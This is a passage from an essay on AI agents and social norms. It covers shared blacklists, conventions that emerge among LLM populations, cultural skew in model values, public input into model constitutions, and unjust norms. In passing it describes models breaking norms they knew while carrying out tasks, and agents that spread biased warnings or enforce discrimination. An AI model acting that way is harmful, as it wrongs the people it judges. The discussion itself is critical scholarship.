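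A fairly accurate agent could still make many mistakes, because most suppliers obey the law. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 suppliers are violators, and that an agent identifies 95 percent of them but also flags 2 percent of the others. It would shun 95 violators and 198 law-abiding suppliers, so about two-thirds of the firms it shunned would be innocent.

The harm would be greater if every agent used the same source. When buyers judge separately, a supplier that 2 percent of them wrongly distrust loses about 2 percent of its customers. If they all rely on one service that wrongly lists the supplier, it may lose all its customers. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers need a common classification to boycott together, but it also leads them to make the same mistakes. A supplier would therefore need notice and a chance to present its evidence before the agents acted, which is one reason for the open process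 that Hadfield and Weingast recommend.

An AI system that applies written rules without taking context into account can make mistakes. Edelman and colleagues give the example of AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. The moderators detect a forbidden word but not that the group accepts its use among members, whereas a human bystander who knew the speakers would probably say nothing.

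Agents could also spread errors by sharing information about each other's partners. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell suggest adapting certificate authorities, which now verify the identity of websites, to certify that an agent meets certain standards of behaviour. Reputation networks could then record what each agent does over time, so that others can avoid those that break the rules. Both would make punishment easier to coordinate, but an agent with a bad record might find it hard to learn who recorded what.

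Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, imagine how this could go wrong in a welfare office. An agent that assesses claims treats some harmless characteristic as a sign of risk. Other agents receive its warnings, adopt the same practice, and gradually converge on treating people with this characteristic as less trustworthy. Those people then get less support, although nobody set out to build a system for scoring citizens.

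Copied warnings would make the error worse if they were counted as independent. If a warning is three times as likely for a fraudulent claim as for an honest one, five independent warnings raise the probability of fraud from 10 percent to about 96 percent, but one warning and four copies of it raise it only to 25 percent.

Darius and colleagues present this as a possible future and say that, to their knowledge, no welfare system yet uses groups of such agents. They base their concern on simpler automated systems that have already caused harm, including SyRI in the Netherlands and Robodebt in Australia. Those cases show that welfare agencies can act on bad automated judgments about many people, but not that agents would develop a scoring system on their own.

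Central control of AI agents is another danger. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell describe a government that asks private employers to fire workers who oppose decrees that no legislature has approved. Its success depends largely on whether employers resist and whether they expect their peers to approve. An AI agent that took its classifications from a government-controlled service might fire the workers at once. Hadfield and Weingast's institution has to serve the people whose help it needs, but a government that could deploy millions of obedient agents would need much less help from people.

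Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want agents to support legitimate institutions and to keep checking whether an institution's decisions still have the community's support. This is hard, since even people disagree about when a government has exceeded its authority. A more cautiously designed agent could refuse business automatically only after a final court ruling, and would refer other cases to the person or company it works for. Some violators would escape punishment, but innocent suppliers would be safer, and no single service could decide whom everyone must avoid.

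### Conventions that AI agents form among themselves

Agents that interact repeatedly may also settle into practices that no institution chose. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies this with a naming game. In each round, two agents each pick a letter from the same list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five rounds, and its instructions don't mention that it belongs to a larger group.

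In the main experiments, 24 copies of one language model played in random pairs, each choosing a letter from a list of ten. The experiments tested four models, including Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At first the agents rarely matched, and several letters were about equally popular. Then one letter quickly spread until every agent chose it. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. This is a convention rather than a social norm, because no bystander penalises anyone for choosing an unusual letter.

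Groups settled on some letters much more often than others. When the list included the whole alphabet, they settled on A because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start. But a group could also develop a preference that its members did not have initially, which Flint Ashery and colleagues call collective bias.

They traced how it arises in a game with only the letters Q and M. On their first move, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is consistent with no preference. On the second move, agents nearly always kept their letter if it had matched and switched if it had not, so the two letters remained about equally common. But by the third move, agents chose M 56.3 percent of the time.

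The difference comes from how agents respond to longer histories. Agents that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next 84.8 percent of the time. Agents with the opposite history, Q and then M, chose Q next only 45.1 percent of the time. The two rates would be equal if agents treated the letters alike. These differences accumulate because each agent that chooses M makes M a slightly better choice for its future partners. A developer who tested only a single agent's first move would miss this bias.

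Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn an established convention. They started with groups in which everyone used the same letter and added agents that always used the other one. With Llama 3, a single stubborn agent in a group of 48 (2 percent) was sometimes enough. With Llama 2, stubborn agents sometimes had to make up 67 percent of the group. It took fewer of them when the established letter was the one the group was less likely to have chosen. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned that letter even without stubborn agents.

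People have played similar games. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers added computer programs to ten groups of people to promote a new name, with the programs making up 15 to 35 percent of each group. The results supported a threshold of about 25 percent. The language models' thresholds varied far more, and knowing how people behave would not have helped much in predicting them.

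In *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) dispute that the agents formed conventions spontaneously. They show that language models recognise the naming game as a coordination game, and argue that the models reproduce outcomes from their training. When they asked a model for the best move after a success, it recommended repeating the same choice.

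In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models believed they were playing with a single partner. If each agent kept the first letter that had worked, different pairs would settle on different letters, and the group would never agree. They add that an agent following a remembered script would not abandon an established letter because a few others used a different one.

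The reply is right that good advice for a pair does not explain how a group reaches agreement. Suppose every agent in the two-letter game repeated its letter after a success and switched after a failure. When an agent playing Q met one playing M, they would swap letters, so the number of agents using each letter would never change. The group can reach agreement only because agents sometimes respond to more of their history than the last round. Barrie and Törnberg are still probably right that the habit of repeating a success comes from training, but that doesn't make the group's behaviour easier to predict.

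The conditions in the experiment are very different from those that shape norms in a real market. The models date from 2023 and 2024, the letters have no inherent value, and all the agents in a group run on the same model. A company would presumably be less willing to give up a profitable practice than an agent is to give up a letter. But purchasing agents might well settle arbitrary questions this way, such as how many days late a delivery must be to count as a breach. Someone who controlled a small share of the agents could then try to move that limit in their own favour.

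The same problem could affect proposals to let AI agents deliberate for people. *Habermolt* (2026) explores this idea and notes that people who use systems such as the Habermas Machine must still find the time to read, write and return as the discussion develops. AI representatives would save them this effort. But if all the representatives ran on one model, they might converge on a position that none of them favoured at first and that the people they represent don't hold. Testing each representative separately would not reveal this, so someone would also have to compare the group's conclusions with what the people themselves decide.

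### Whether AI use makes people's judgments more alike

People who use the same AI systems might also come to hold more similar views, and the Habermas Machine experiments provide some evidence of this. The share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent in one of the main experiments. Participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's after 30.1 percent of discussions, and that it had not changed after 60.3 percent.

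All the groups in the citizens' assembly discussed the same nine questions. Tessler and colleagues also found that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of them. Support rose from 60 to 75 percent for reducing the prison population, from 39 to 51 percent for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, and from 42 to 57 percent for encouraging national pride. Views on Brexit did not change.

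Habermas's theory would predict such shifts if people were persuading each other with good arguments. A biased machine could also produce them, since every group used the same machine. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further toward a position when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. The shifts also don't fit a simple political slant, because easier asylum and national pride usually appeal to different parts of the electorate.

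This check could easily miss a weak influence from the machine's wording because it relied on a rough measure. Tessler and colleagues used software to estimate each text's position on a question, and for the participants' own opinions, these estimates explained only about 41 percent of the variation in the participants' ratings.

In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that people's views converged similarly in discussions where the group preferred the human mediator's statement. Much of the effect may therefore come from giving a group one carefully written compromise to consider, whoever writes it. However, one AI system could write compromises for thousands of groups, while a human mediator influences only one. The Habermas Machine is designed to find agreement, so its effect may be larger than that of an ordinary assistant. Participants rated their views again immediately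 after the discussions, so the study doesn't show whether the changes lasted.

Making people's judgments more similar can help a community coordinate, but it would weaken an institution that relies on juries. Suppose each of five jurors has a 70 percent chance of correctly judging how the community classifies an act. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. If they all adopt the answer of the same AI system, which is also right 70 percent of the time, the majority will be right only 70 percent of the time, the same as a single juror. The jury would also stop being a useful check on a service that uses a similar model to predict the jury's verdicts, because both would tend to make the same mistakes.

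A Model Specification Institution could reduce this risk by having jurors record a verdict before they consult any AI system. Participants in the Habermas Machine's procedure already do something similar when they write down their opinions before seeing any of the machine's drafts.

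## Whose norms are encoded

Even if jurors record a verdict before consulting an AI system, its answer can still influence them. That answer depends partly on norms the system acquired during development, from people whom neither the jurors nor their community chose.

### Where norms enter a model

A language model first acquires norms from its training text. If most of that text is in English, the model learns mostly what people who write in English praise and condemn. The developer decides which text to collect and what to filter out, and the writers have no say. But the developer can only collect text that exists, and some communities have published very little.

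Norms also come from the paid raters whose preferences guide RLHF. The developer chooses these raters and writes their instructions. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes an Anthropic model trained mostly on English text. The people who rated its helpfulness were mostly North Americans, with demographics that roughly matched the United States census.

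The developer's specification adds norms that staff have written or borrowed. Some principles for the model that Durmus and colleagues studied came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and others encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

Norms also enter through instructions given to a model after training. An operator is a business that builds a product on a model, such as a bank with a chat assistant. It gives the model standing instructions that its customers, the users, usually don't see, and users add their own requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both rank these instructions in their specifications. Broadly, the operator can adjust the model's conduct within limits the developer sets, and the user can adjust it within the limits the operator sets.

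### Early evidence of a skew

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and scored how closely each model's answers matched each group's:

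score = 1 − W/(N − 1).

N is the number of possible answers, and W is the average number of steps answers would have to move to turn one set into the other. Suppose half of a group picks the first of four answers and half picks the second. A model that always picks the first has a W of 0.5 and scores 0.83, while one that always picks the fourth has a W of 2.5 and scores 0.17.

OpenAI's davinci, trained only on internet text, matched very conservative and very liberal Americans about equally well, with scores of 0.772 and 0.768. Text-davinci-003, a later model that OpenAI also trained on human feedback, scored lower for both groups, with a larger drop for very conservative Americans (to 0.661) than for very liberal ones (to 0.711). One reason for the lower scores is that the later model's answers often reflected only the dominant view of a single group. For example, it assigned more than 99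 percent probability to approving of Joe Biden. All nine models represented people over 65, Mormons and widowed people poorly.

This pattern suggests that feedback training contributes to the skew. But Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of feedback training in Anthropic's model and found no strong effect on whose opinions its answers resembled. The source of the skew may differ between developers.

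Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. Overall, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. But the model was far even from American opinion when asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more. It gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy in the surveys.

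Surveys compare a model with what people believe, but people may want something else from an assistant. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records conversations between 1,500 people born in 75 countries and 21 models, on topics the participants chose. At the start of each conversation, participants rated answers from up to four models. The models' rankings depended on who took part. Mistral-7b rose seven places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants from Africa, and llama-7b fell seven when they counted only those from Asia.

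Kirk and colleagues also simulated small panels that each picked one model for everybody. Panels of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that suited Americans well on average but suited non-white Americans less well than the models representative panels chose. No choice could have pleased everyone, since even the model Americans chose most often won only 45 percent of the time when it was among the options, compared with about 25 percent by chance. The participants were all English-speaking online workers, so the study probably understates how much people disagree worldwide.

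### Newer models

The skew persists in models newer than those of 2023. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose between answers that expressed different values. For example, someone who writes that she is struggling with a loss might get an answer that appeals to her faith or a secular one about giving herself time to heal.

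Zhang and colleagues placed each person's choices on two scales, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. People within each country varied widely, but all 21 models gave almost exclusively secular and self-expressive answers in English. Fifty-nine percent of people preferred answers that were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any model's. The skew was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

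The same study explains how a skew can persist even if a developer hires a very diverse group of raters. Raters usually choose from up to four model-generated answers. On average, only 15 percent of these sets contained a traditional answer, so a rater who wanted one usually could not choose it. When Zhang and colleagues asked a single model for four answers that represented diverse values, the share rose to 60 percent. The models could evidently produce traditional answers but seldom did so by default.

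Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, to four models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They scored the distance between a model's answer and a country's answers from 0, for a perfect match, to 1. Across 13 combinations of country and language, the models' ordinary English answers were on average 0.31 to 0.37 away. Some of this distance is unavoidable, because a model gave one answer while people within a country disagreed with each other. If a country splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, even the majority answer is 0.4 away.

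*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reports that models' survey answers usually resemble those of people in the United States or other Western countries, but it cites one survey on which GPT-4 matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

### How far to trust survey answers

A model's answers can change for reasons unrelated to values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by reordering the options in survey questions or asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries on the same questions. A researcher who reversed the options could therefore conclude that a model aligned with a different culture.

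Forced choices can also give misleading results. Another group asked models to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. Khan and colleagues report that the group's main findings did not hold when models could answer that they were indifferent.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much of this variation is noise. They put ten survey questions to twelve models, most of them small or old, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among them. For each model and question, they calculated

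noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt)/σ_culture.

Here σ_seed is how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, σ_prompt is how much they vary when the wording changes, and σ_culture is how much average answers differ between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 measurable cases. Making the prompt friendlier or more combative moved one model 2.4 units on a standard map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries.

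These results count against claims that one model is closer to Sweden and another to Canada. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the models share a skew, because σ_culture measures differences between models, not between countries. If every model rated the acceptability of divorce at 8 or 9 out of 10, and rewording moved each rating by a point, the ratio would be high, but all the models would still be far from a country whose people average 3. In Nguyen and Ahmad's results, all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map fell in its self-expressive half.

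Even stable answers might not predict conduct. In the NormAct experiments, models that apparently knew a norm often broke it while carrying out a task. Khan and colleagues looked for values in models' decisions by having them judge job applications. They created two versions of each of 600 cover letters, expressing opposite cultural values such as individualism and collectivism. The models' preferences were again unstable when the evaluation format changed. Zhang and colleagues provide perhaps the best evidence of a skew that affects users, because they examined free answers to ordinary requests. But they classified the answers with GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels only 80 to 91 percent of the time, and none of the models had to act.

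Opinion surveys also don't measure norms directly, since someone who tells a pollster that divorce is wrong may never criticise a divorced neighbour.

### The excluded third buyer

An agent that learns norms from a community's own sanctions, rather than from distant raters, can still learn biased ones, because a community can enforce its norms reliably and still leave some of its members unprotected. Hadfield and Weingast give an example in the 2011 draft of their article. Buyers A and B belong to the elite, and a third buyer, C, is a peasant. If a boycott by A and B is enough to deter the seller, the common logic can treat a bad delivery as wrongful only when the victim is A or B.

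In the earlier example, the seller saves 5.5 by cheating one buyer and loses 4.05 in discounted profit for each buyer who boycotts him in the next period, so C cannot deter him alone. A and B could deter him from cheating her, but they would gain nothing from it, and each would give up a profit of 6 whenever they punished him on her behalf. If the common logic covers half of the wrongs that matter to A and B, they earn 8 per period, while C earns 6, the same as she would without any legal order.

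C's position improves if the others need her. Hadfield and Weingast suppose that the seller may be able to sell to only two of the three buyers in the next period, with each pair equally likely. A and B then cannot be sure of deterring him without C, so a workable common logic has to cover her too. Shared enforcement thus protects everyone whose help is needed for punishment, however poor they are, and no one else.

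An AI agent that inferred this market's norms from sanctions would see that nobody penalises the seller for cheating C, and would correctly predict that the community classifies this as acceptable. If it traded on the seller's behalf and cheated C at every opportunity, it would have no sanction regret, because that measure counts only acts the community classifies as impermissible.

AI companies may have similar incentives. A developer needs to attract paying customers and satisfy regulators in its largest markets. People who speak a language with few paying customers can put little pressure on the developer by refusing to buy, even if its model affects them through an employer or a welfare office. Hadfield and Weingast's model, though not about AI companies, gives a reason to doubt that commercial pressure alone will lead developers to take everyone's norms into account.

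### Why developers write their own specifications

Developers give several reasons for writing these texts. When Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023, it argued that AI models will have values whether or not anyone intends them to, so developers should make those values explicit and easy to change. It added that written principles reduce the need for people to read disturbing material. Anthropic acknowledged that the selection of principles reflected its own choices, and in a later constitution it emphasises that it is ultimately responsible for Claude. OpenAI said that it published its Model Spec in 2024 partly to encourage public discussion about how models should behave.

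*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares alignment with legal reasoning, independently supports the argument from transparency. It points out that the public can read and debate a constitution much more easily than the choices of crowdworkers. Thousands of unexplained ratings contain no sentence that a critic could quote and object to.

Critics reply that publishing a rule does not give its author the right to impose it. Kolt and colleagues write that decisions about what goes into a specification are often opaque and lack sufficient public input or scrutiny. They note that private companies make these decisions, whereas democratic lawmaking is ideally open and accountable to the public. A developer writes the rules, trains the model on them, decides whether the model has broken them, and can revise them at any time. Someone who loses a job because of a model's judgment cannot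 vote on the rules and usually gets no hearing to contest the outcome.

Developers could answer that dissatisfied customers can switch to a competitor, which gives customers some power but gives none to people who never chose the model. Switching also helps little if all the competitors lean the same way, as the 21 models in Zhang and colleagues' study did. Responsibility is a better argument for company control, since somebody must be able to correct a dangerous model quickly. But a company can be responsible for carrying out rules that others have written, as a builder is responsible for following a building code.

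### Asking the public

Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried giving the public a larger role. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how about a thousand Americans contributed to a constitution and how a model trained on it behaved.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults representative of the United States by age, gender, income and region, but could not balance the sample by race. Huang and colleagues also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They thought the filter would not distort the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by then. The filter still excluded many people who might encounter AI systems at work or in public services.

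Participants voted on short statements about how an AI system should behave, and could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After removing duplicates and statements that were irrelevant, offensive or incomprehensible, the researchers had 275 left. They sorted the participants by voting pattern into two opinion groups, and gave each statement s a score for consensus across the groups:

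GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s).

Suppose the groups have 650 and 350 members. A statement with support from 95 percent of the larger group and 70 percent of the smaller one scores 0.67. A statement with support from 86 percent of each group scores 0.74, although it has slightly fewer supporters overall. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution.

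The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, but the model with the public constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer.

This is evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but weaker evidence that the public's wishes determined what the model did. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, notes that researchers had not yet investigated whether models follow specific principles.

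The organisers also kept much of the control. They chose the country, wrote 21 statements to start the vote, and based seven of these on Anthropic's own constitution. They removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means to do this. They also merged and reworded statements, and stopped at 95 ideas to match the number in Anthropic's constitution. They explained these choices openly, and the starting statements probably had little effect among so many others. But the participants had no vote on the procedure and could not require Anthropic to use the result in its products.

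*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers this objection, since a large group cannot pass a statement that a smaller group rejects. But it only protects minorities that show up as a separate group. If 50 members of the group of 650 reject a statement and everyone else supports it, the statement scores 0.92 and passes easily, even if those 50 are the only participants with a disability that the statement concerns.

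### Why voting can't settle everything

Participants in that experiment judged one statement at a time. A community choosing between competing rules might instead ask people to rank them, but the result may then depend on who organises the vote.

Suppose a company's AI assistant discovers that an employee has broken a safety rule. It could report him to management, warn him privately or stay silent. Three equally large groups of employees rank these options as follows:

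| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Report | Warn | Stay silent |
| Floor workers | Warn | Stay silent | Report |
| Office workers | Stay silent | Report | Warn |

The office workers would rather the assistant stayed out of such matters, but if it does act, they want it to go through official channels. Two of the three groups prefer reporting to warning, two prefer warning to silence, and two prefer silence to reporting. Whichever rule the company adopts, a two-thirds majority would prefer a different one, a situation economists call a majority cycle.

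The person who sets the order of votes can therefore choose the outcome. If employees first vote between reporting and warning, reporting wins and then loses to silence. If they start with warning and silence, warning wins and then loses to reporting. If they start with silence and reporting, silence wins and then loses to warning.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no clever way of counting rankings removes every difficulty of this kind. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. Arrow's theorem says that no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions:

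- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always decide the group's.

Points systems, for example, break the second condition. Suppose three employees rank the options as the safety staff do and two as the floor workers do. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, warning wins with 7 points, ahead of reporting with 6 and silence with 2. Without silence, which nobody ranked first, reporting beats warning by three votes to two.

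Voting can still be useful despite the theorem, because many groups have no cycles and people can vote in ways that don't involve rankings. Huang and colleagues' participants avoided ranking by judging each statement separately, but people who vote this way may approve statements that conflict. Two of the starting statements were that the AI should not say racist things and that it should protect free speech even when content is offensive. A public could endorse both and leave the developer to decide between them in a particular case. Someone also has to choose the voting method, and that choice can affect which norms the model follows.

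### Fitting models to different groups

Pluralistic alignment is the effort to build AI systems that can serve people whose values conflict. One approach adapts a model to each user or region, so that people don't have to agree on a single constitution. Another trains a model to give each answer about as often as people in a population would. If 70 percent of people accept a practice, the model would endorse it about 70 percent of the time. That may suit a simulated opinion poll, but it would poorly serve someone who needs to know whether she will offend her hosts.

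Adapting models to local norms is difficult. When Wedgwood and colleagues mentioned the user's country to GPT-5.4, the average distance between its answers and that country's survey answers fell only from 0.343 to 0.336. When they asked it to predict how a person from the country would answer, the distance fell to 0.270. The model had some information about other countries' values but made little use of it when the prompt only mentioned the user's country. Mentioning the country moved Qwen3-235B's answers slightly further from the survey answers. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a 2024 study of older GPT models found that cultural prompts improved the match in more than 70 percent of countries but did not eliminate the bias.

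Naming a country in the prompt can also produce a stereotype. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. It chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8 percent of the time by default, and 73.9 percent of the time when asked how someone from Russia would answer. In the survey, about 31 percent of both Russians and Americans chose that answer, and 42 percent of Russians considered such sex acceptable.

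Better data could reduce these errors but would not resolve the more basic problem that people within a country hold different values. Zhang and colleagues found sharp differences in all five countries they surveyed. A model that matched the average Indian would fail many Indians, much as one that matches the average American fails many Americans. Adapting to each individual avoids this, but Santurkar and colleagues warn that it could create echo chambers and increase polarisation. It also does not settle whose values to follow when one person's request affects people with other values.

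### One act, two communities

Even a single user can belong to communities whose norms conflict. Suppose a hospital manager also belongs to an association of families who emigrated from the same village. Its members think anyone with a good position has a duty to help relatives find work, and they shun those who refuse. She asks the hospital's AI assistant to write a strong recommendation for her cousin and to leave out that they are related. The association's members would approve, but the hospital treats an undisclosed family tie as misconduct.

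An assistant with perfect knowledge of both communities could predict each verdict, but these predictions would not settle which norm it should follow. The manager has a claim to decide because she will face any sanctions. The hospital also has a claim because it employs her and provides the assistant. The other applicants have a stake too, and they never agreed to the association's rules.

Courts have established principles for deciding whose law governs a cross-border dispute. Kolt and colleagues ask who should make this decision for AI systems, and list legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates. Villages and workplaces mostly lack such principles for deciding whose informal norms apply. Employment law may settle part of the question by limiting how far a family can influence hiring at a public hospital.

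The hospital seems to have the better claim to decide whether she discloses the relationship, because hiding it could deprive other applicants of a fair chance. The association has a better claim to decide whether she should help her cousin at all. The assistant could respect both by writing an honest recommendation that mentions the family tie, although the association might still think she had let her cousin down.

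The developer has probably settled much of this in advance. Because its specification ranks the operator above the user on such matters, the hospital's instructions prevail. If the manager uses her own assistant at home, there may be no operator instructions, and the outcome depends more on the model's default. A model trained mainly on English-language writing about workplaces may treat the request as plain nepotism and fail to account for a second community that sees a duty.

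### Bodies that developers do not choose

A more radical remedy is to take the decision away from developers. Under the proposal for Model Specification Institutions, democratic procedures determine who sits on the body that writes the specification. Kolt and colleagues would have AI systems follow existing law, which in a democracy already comes from institutions that people recognise as legitimate. Either approach would give the hospital's other applicants some indirect influence over the assistant's rules, which they do not have when the developer writes them.

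An assembly that set norms for an AI system would still need a constituency. An assembly of American citizens has a better claim than a company's staff to set norms for Americans, but no obvious right to set them for users in India or Brazil. If each country had its own assembly, it would still be unclear whose rules apply across borders. Authoritarian governments would also claim the right to write AI specifications for the people they rule, and could use that right to silence them.

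A democratic body would help C, the excluded third buyer, in one respect, because she would have a vote whether or not the others needed her help. But A and B could still outvote her, and a specification that let the seller cheat peasants would then have the support of two-thirds of the buyers.

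## Norms that are unjust

If A and B vote to let the seller cheat C, the fact that C also had a vote doesn't make the rule any fairer. Norms that nobody voted on can be just as unfair. Suppose the landlords in a town refuse to rent to members of a religious minority, which no law forbids, and neighbours stop speaking to any landlord who rents to them. If a letting company there uses an AI agent to screen applicants, and the agent has learned the town's norms well, it will reject applicants from that minority.

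### The objection

The objection starts from the premise that a norm is whatever classification a group enforces, fair or not. Groups have enforced grave wrongs. White Southerners in the United States upheld racial segregation with boycotts and violence as well as laws, and under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, people who sheltered a runaway slave could go to prison. An agent that reliably follows and enforces its group's norms will therefore sometimes help to enforce a wrong.

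The conclusion holds only if the agent has no other standard that overrides the norms. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper suggests such a standard when it describes a democratic order as one whose main institutions reflect the equal worth and dignity of all. It also adds "(fair)" before "punishment" where it says agents should avoid predicted punishment and take part in punishing others. These additions would stop the letting agent from enforcing the town's norm, but they come from a moral view about democracy, not from the theory of norms. The paper's measure of compliance leaves them out, so an agent that rejected every minority family would score perfectly, as would one that cheated C.

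Better representation would not solve the problem. Suppose the town surveyed every adult, counted the minority's answers equally, and found that 95 percent accepted the practice, including many minority members who had grown up with it. An agent trained on the survey would represent the town accurately and still treat the families unjustly. An unrepresentative process can also produce a just result, as when a few unelected judges strike down a popular discriminatory rule.

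### Whether a group can be wrong about its own norms

Moral relativism, as meant here, holds that a group's norms settle what is right within that group. On this view, the town cannot be mistaken about its own letting practice, and the agent should turn the families away. This is awkward for reformers, because a resident who calls the practice wrong is mistaken until she persuades enough of her neighbours. The relativist also has to say which group counts, since the minority, the town and the country may all judge the refusal differently. Relativism also doesn't require outsiders to defer to the town. If the developer's society condemns discrimination, building the agent would be wrong by that society's norms.

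Moral realists think that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone believes, so a norm is at most evidence of what is right. It can be good evidence, because a long-lived practice may reflect experience that no individual has, as when cooks add ash to maize without knowing why. But the town's norm is poor evidence of what the minority deserves. The people who enforce it don't bear its burden, and they learned it from each other, so their agreement adds little evidence. A realist who opposes discrimination would want the agent to treat all applicants alike. She would also have to accept that the agent or its developer might be mistaken in some other case.

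The philosopher Gerald Gaus took a position between these two in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). He argued that a social rule has authority only if each person subject to it has sufficient reason, given her own values, to accept it over having no rule on the matter. The minority families have no sufficient reason to accept a rule that shuts them out of housing, so the rule has no authority over anyone, however many people endorse it, and the agent may ignore it. To apply this test, an agent would have to consider the reasons of people whose objections never show up as sanctions.

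Gaus's test can also defeat good rules. A landlord who dislikes the minority might prefer no rule to one that requires equal treatment. If his reason counts, neither rule binds, and he can do as he likes. How often this happens depends on how much a theorist adjusts people's actual reasons to correct for ignorance and poor thinking.

### Wicked law and orderly procedure

Hadfield and Weingast's institution classifies conduct by general, public and impartial procedures. One might hope that these would keep out the worst rules. Hart and Fuller debated whether a similar hope was justified in 1958, with Nazi Germany as their main example.

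The German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch once believed that even an evil statute was valid law. After the Nazi period, he concluded that a statute contrary to basic principles of humanity was not law at all, and that judges should disregard it. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, sympathised but thought that Radbruch had overvalued legal validity, because the fact that a statute is law does not settle whether to obey it.

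Hart and Radbruch also disagreed about actual cases. *The Grudge Informer Case Revisited* (Dyzenhaus, 2008) retells one as Hart presented it. In 1944, a German woman reported her husband to the authorities for insulting Hitler while on leave. In 1949, a court had to decide whether she had illegally deprived him of his liberty, a crime under an 1871 code that had stayed in force throughout the Nazi years. A court that followed Radbruch could convict her by treating the Nazi law against such insults as void. Gross (2021) explains that Hart rejected this solution and preferred a new, openly retrospective law. Hart wrote that "the thing to do with a moral quandary is not to hide it", and he wanted legislators to admit that punishing people for acts that were legal at the time is also an evil.

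In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) replied that Hart had taken the existence of Nazi law for granted. Fuller imagined a selfish monarch who issues commands but forgets to check who has obeyed them, so he often punishes the loyal and rewards the disobedient. Even this monarch cannot get what he wants until his actions match his words. Fuller called such requirements the internal morality of law. He concluded that a legal system exists to a greater or lesser degree, so one has to ask how much law survived under the Nazis.

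He also thought that orderly procedure improves the content of law, because coherence has more affinity with goodness than with evil. People who have to explain and justify their decisions, he argued, will generally make better ones, and even perverted regimes hesitate to write cruelty into their statutes. Hart had already described a case that counts against this. A judge sentencing a critic of the Nazi regime could reason carefully about which punishment would best terrorise the public and keep the prisoner's family in suspense. His decision would be just as evil, even though it was intelligent and purposeful.

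Hart and Fuller disagreed less than this suggests. According to Pomona College's course notes, Hart largely agreed that officials must run a legal system fairly in some respects to run it effectively, but he pointed out that an effective system can still have wicked laws. Dyzenhaus sides with Fuller on the informer case because he thinks Hart's call for candour doesn't capture the difficulties such a case presents to a judge.

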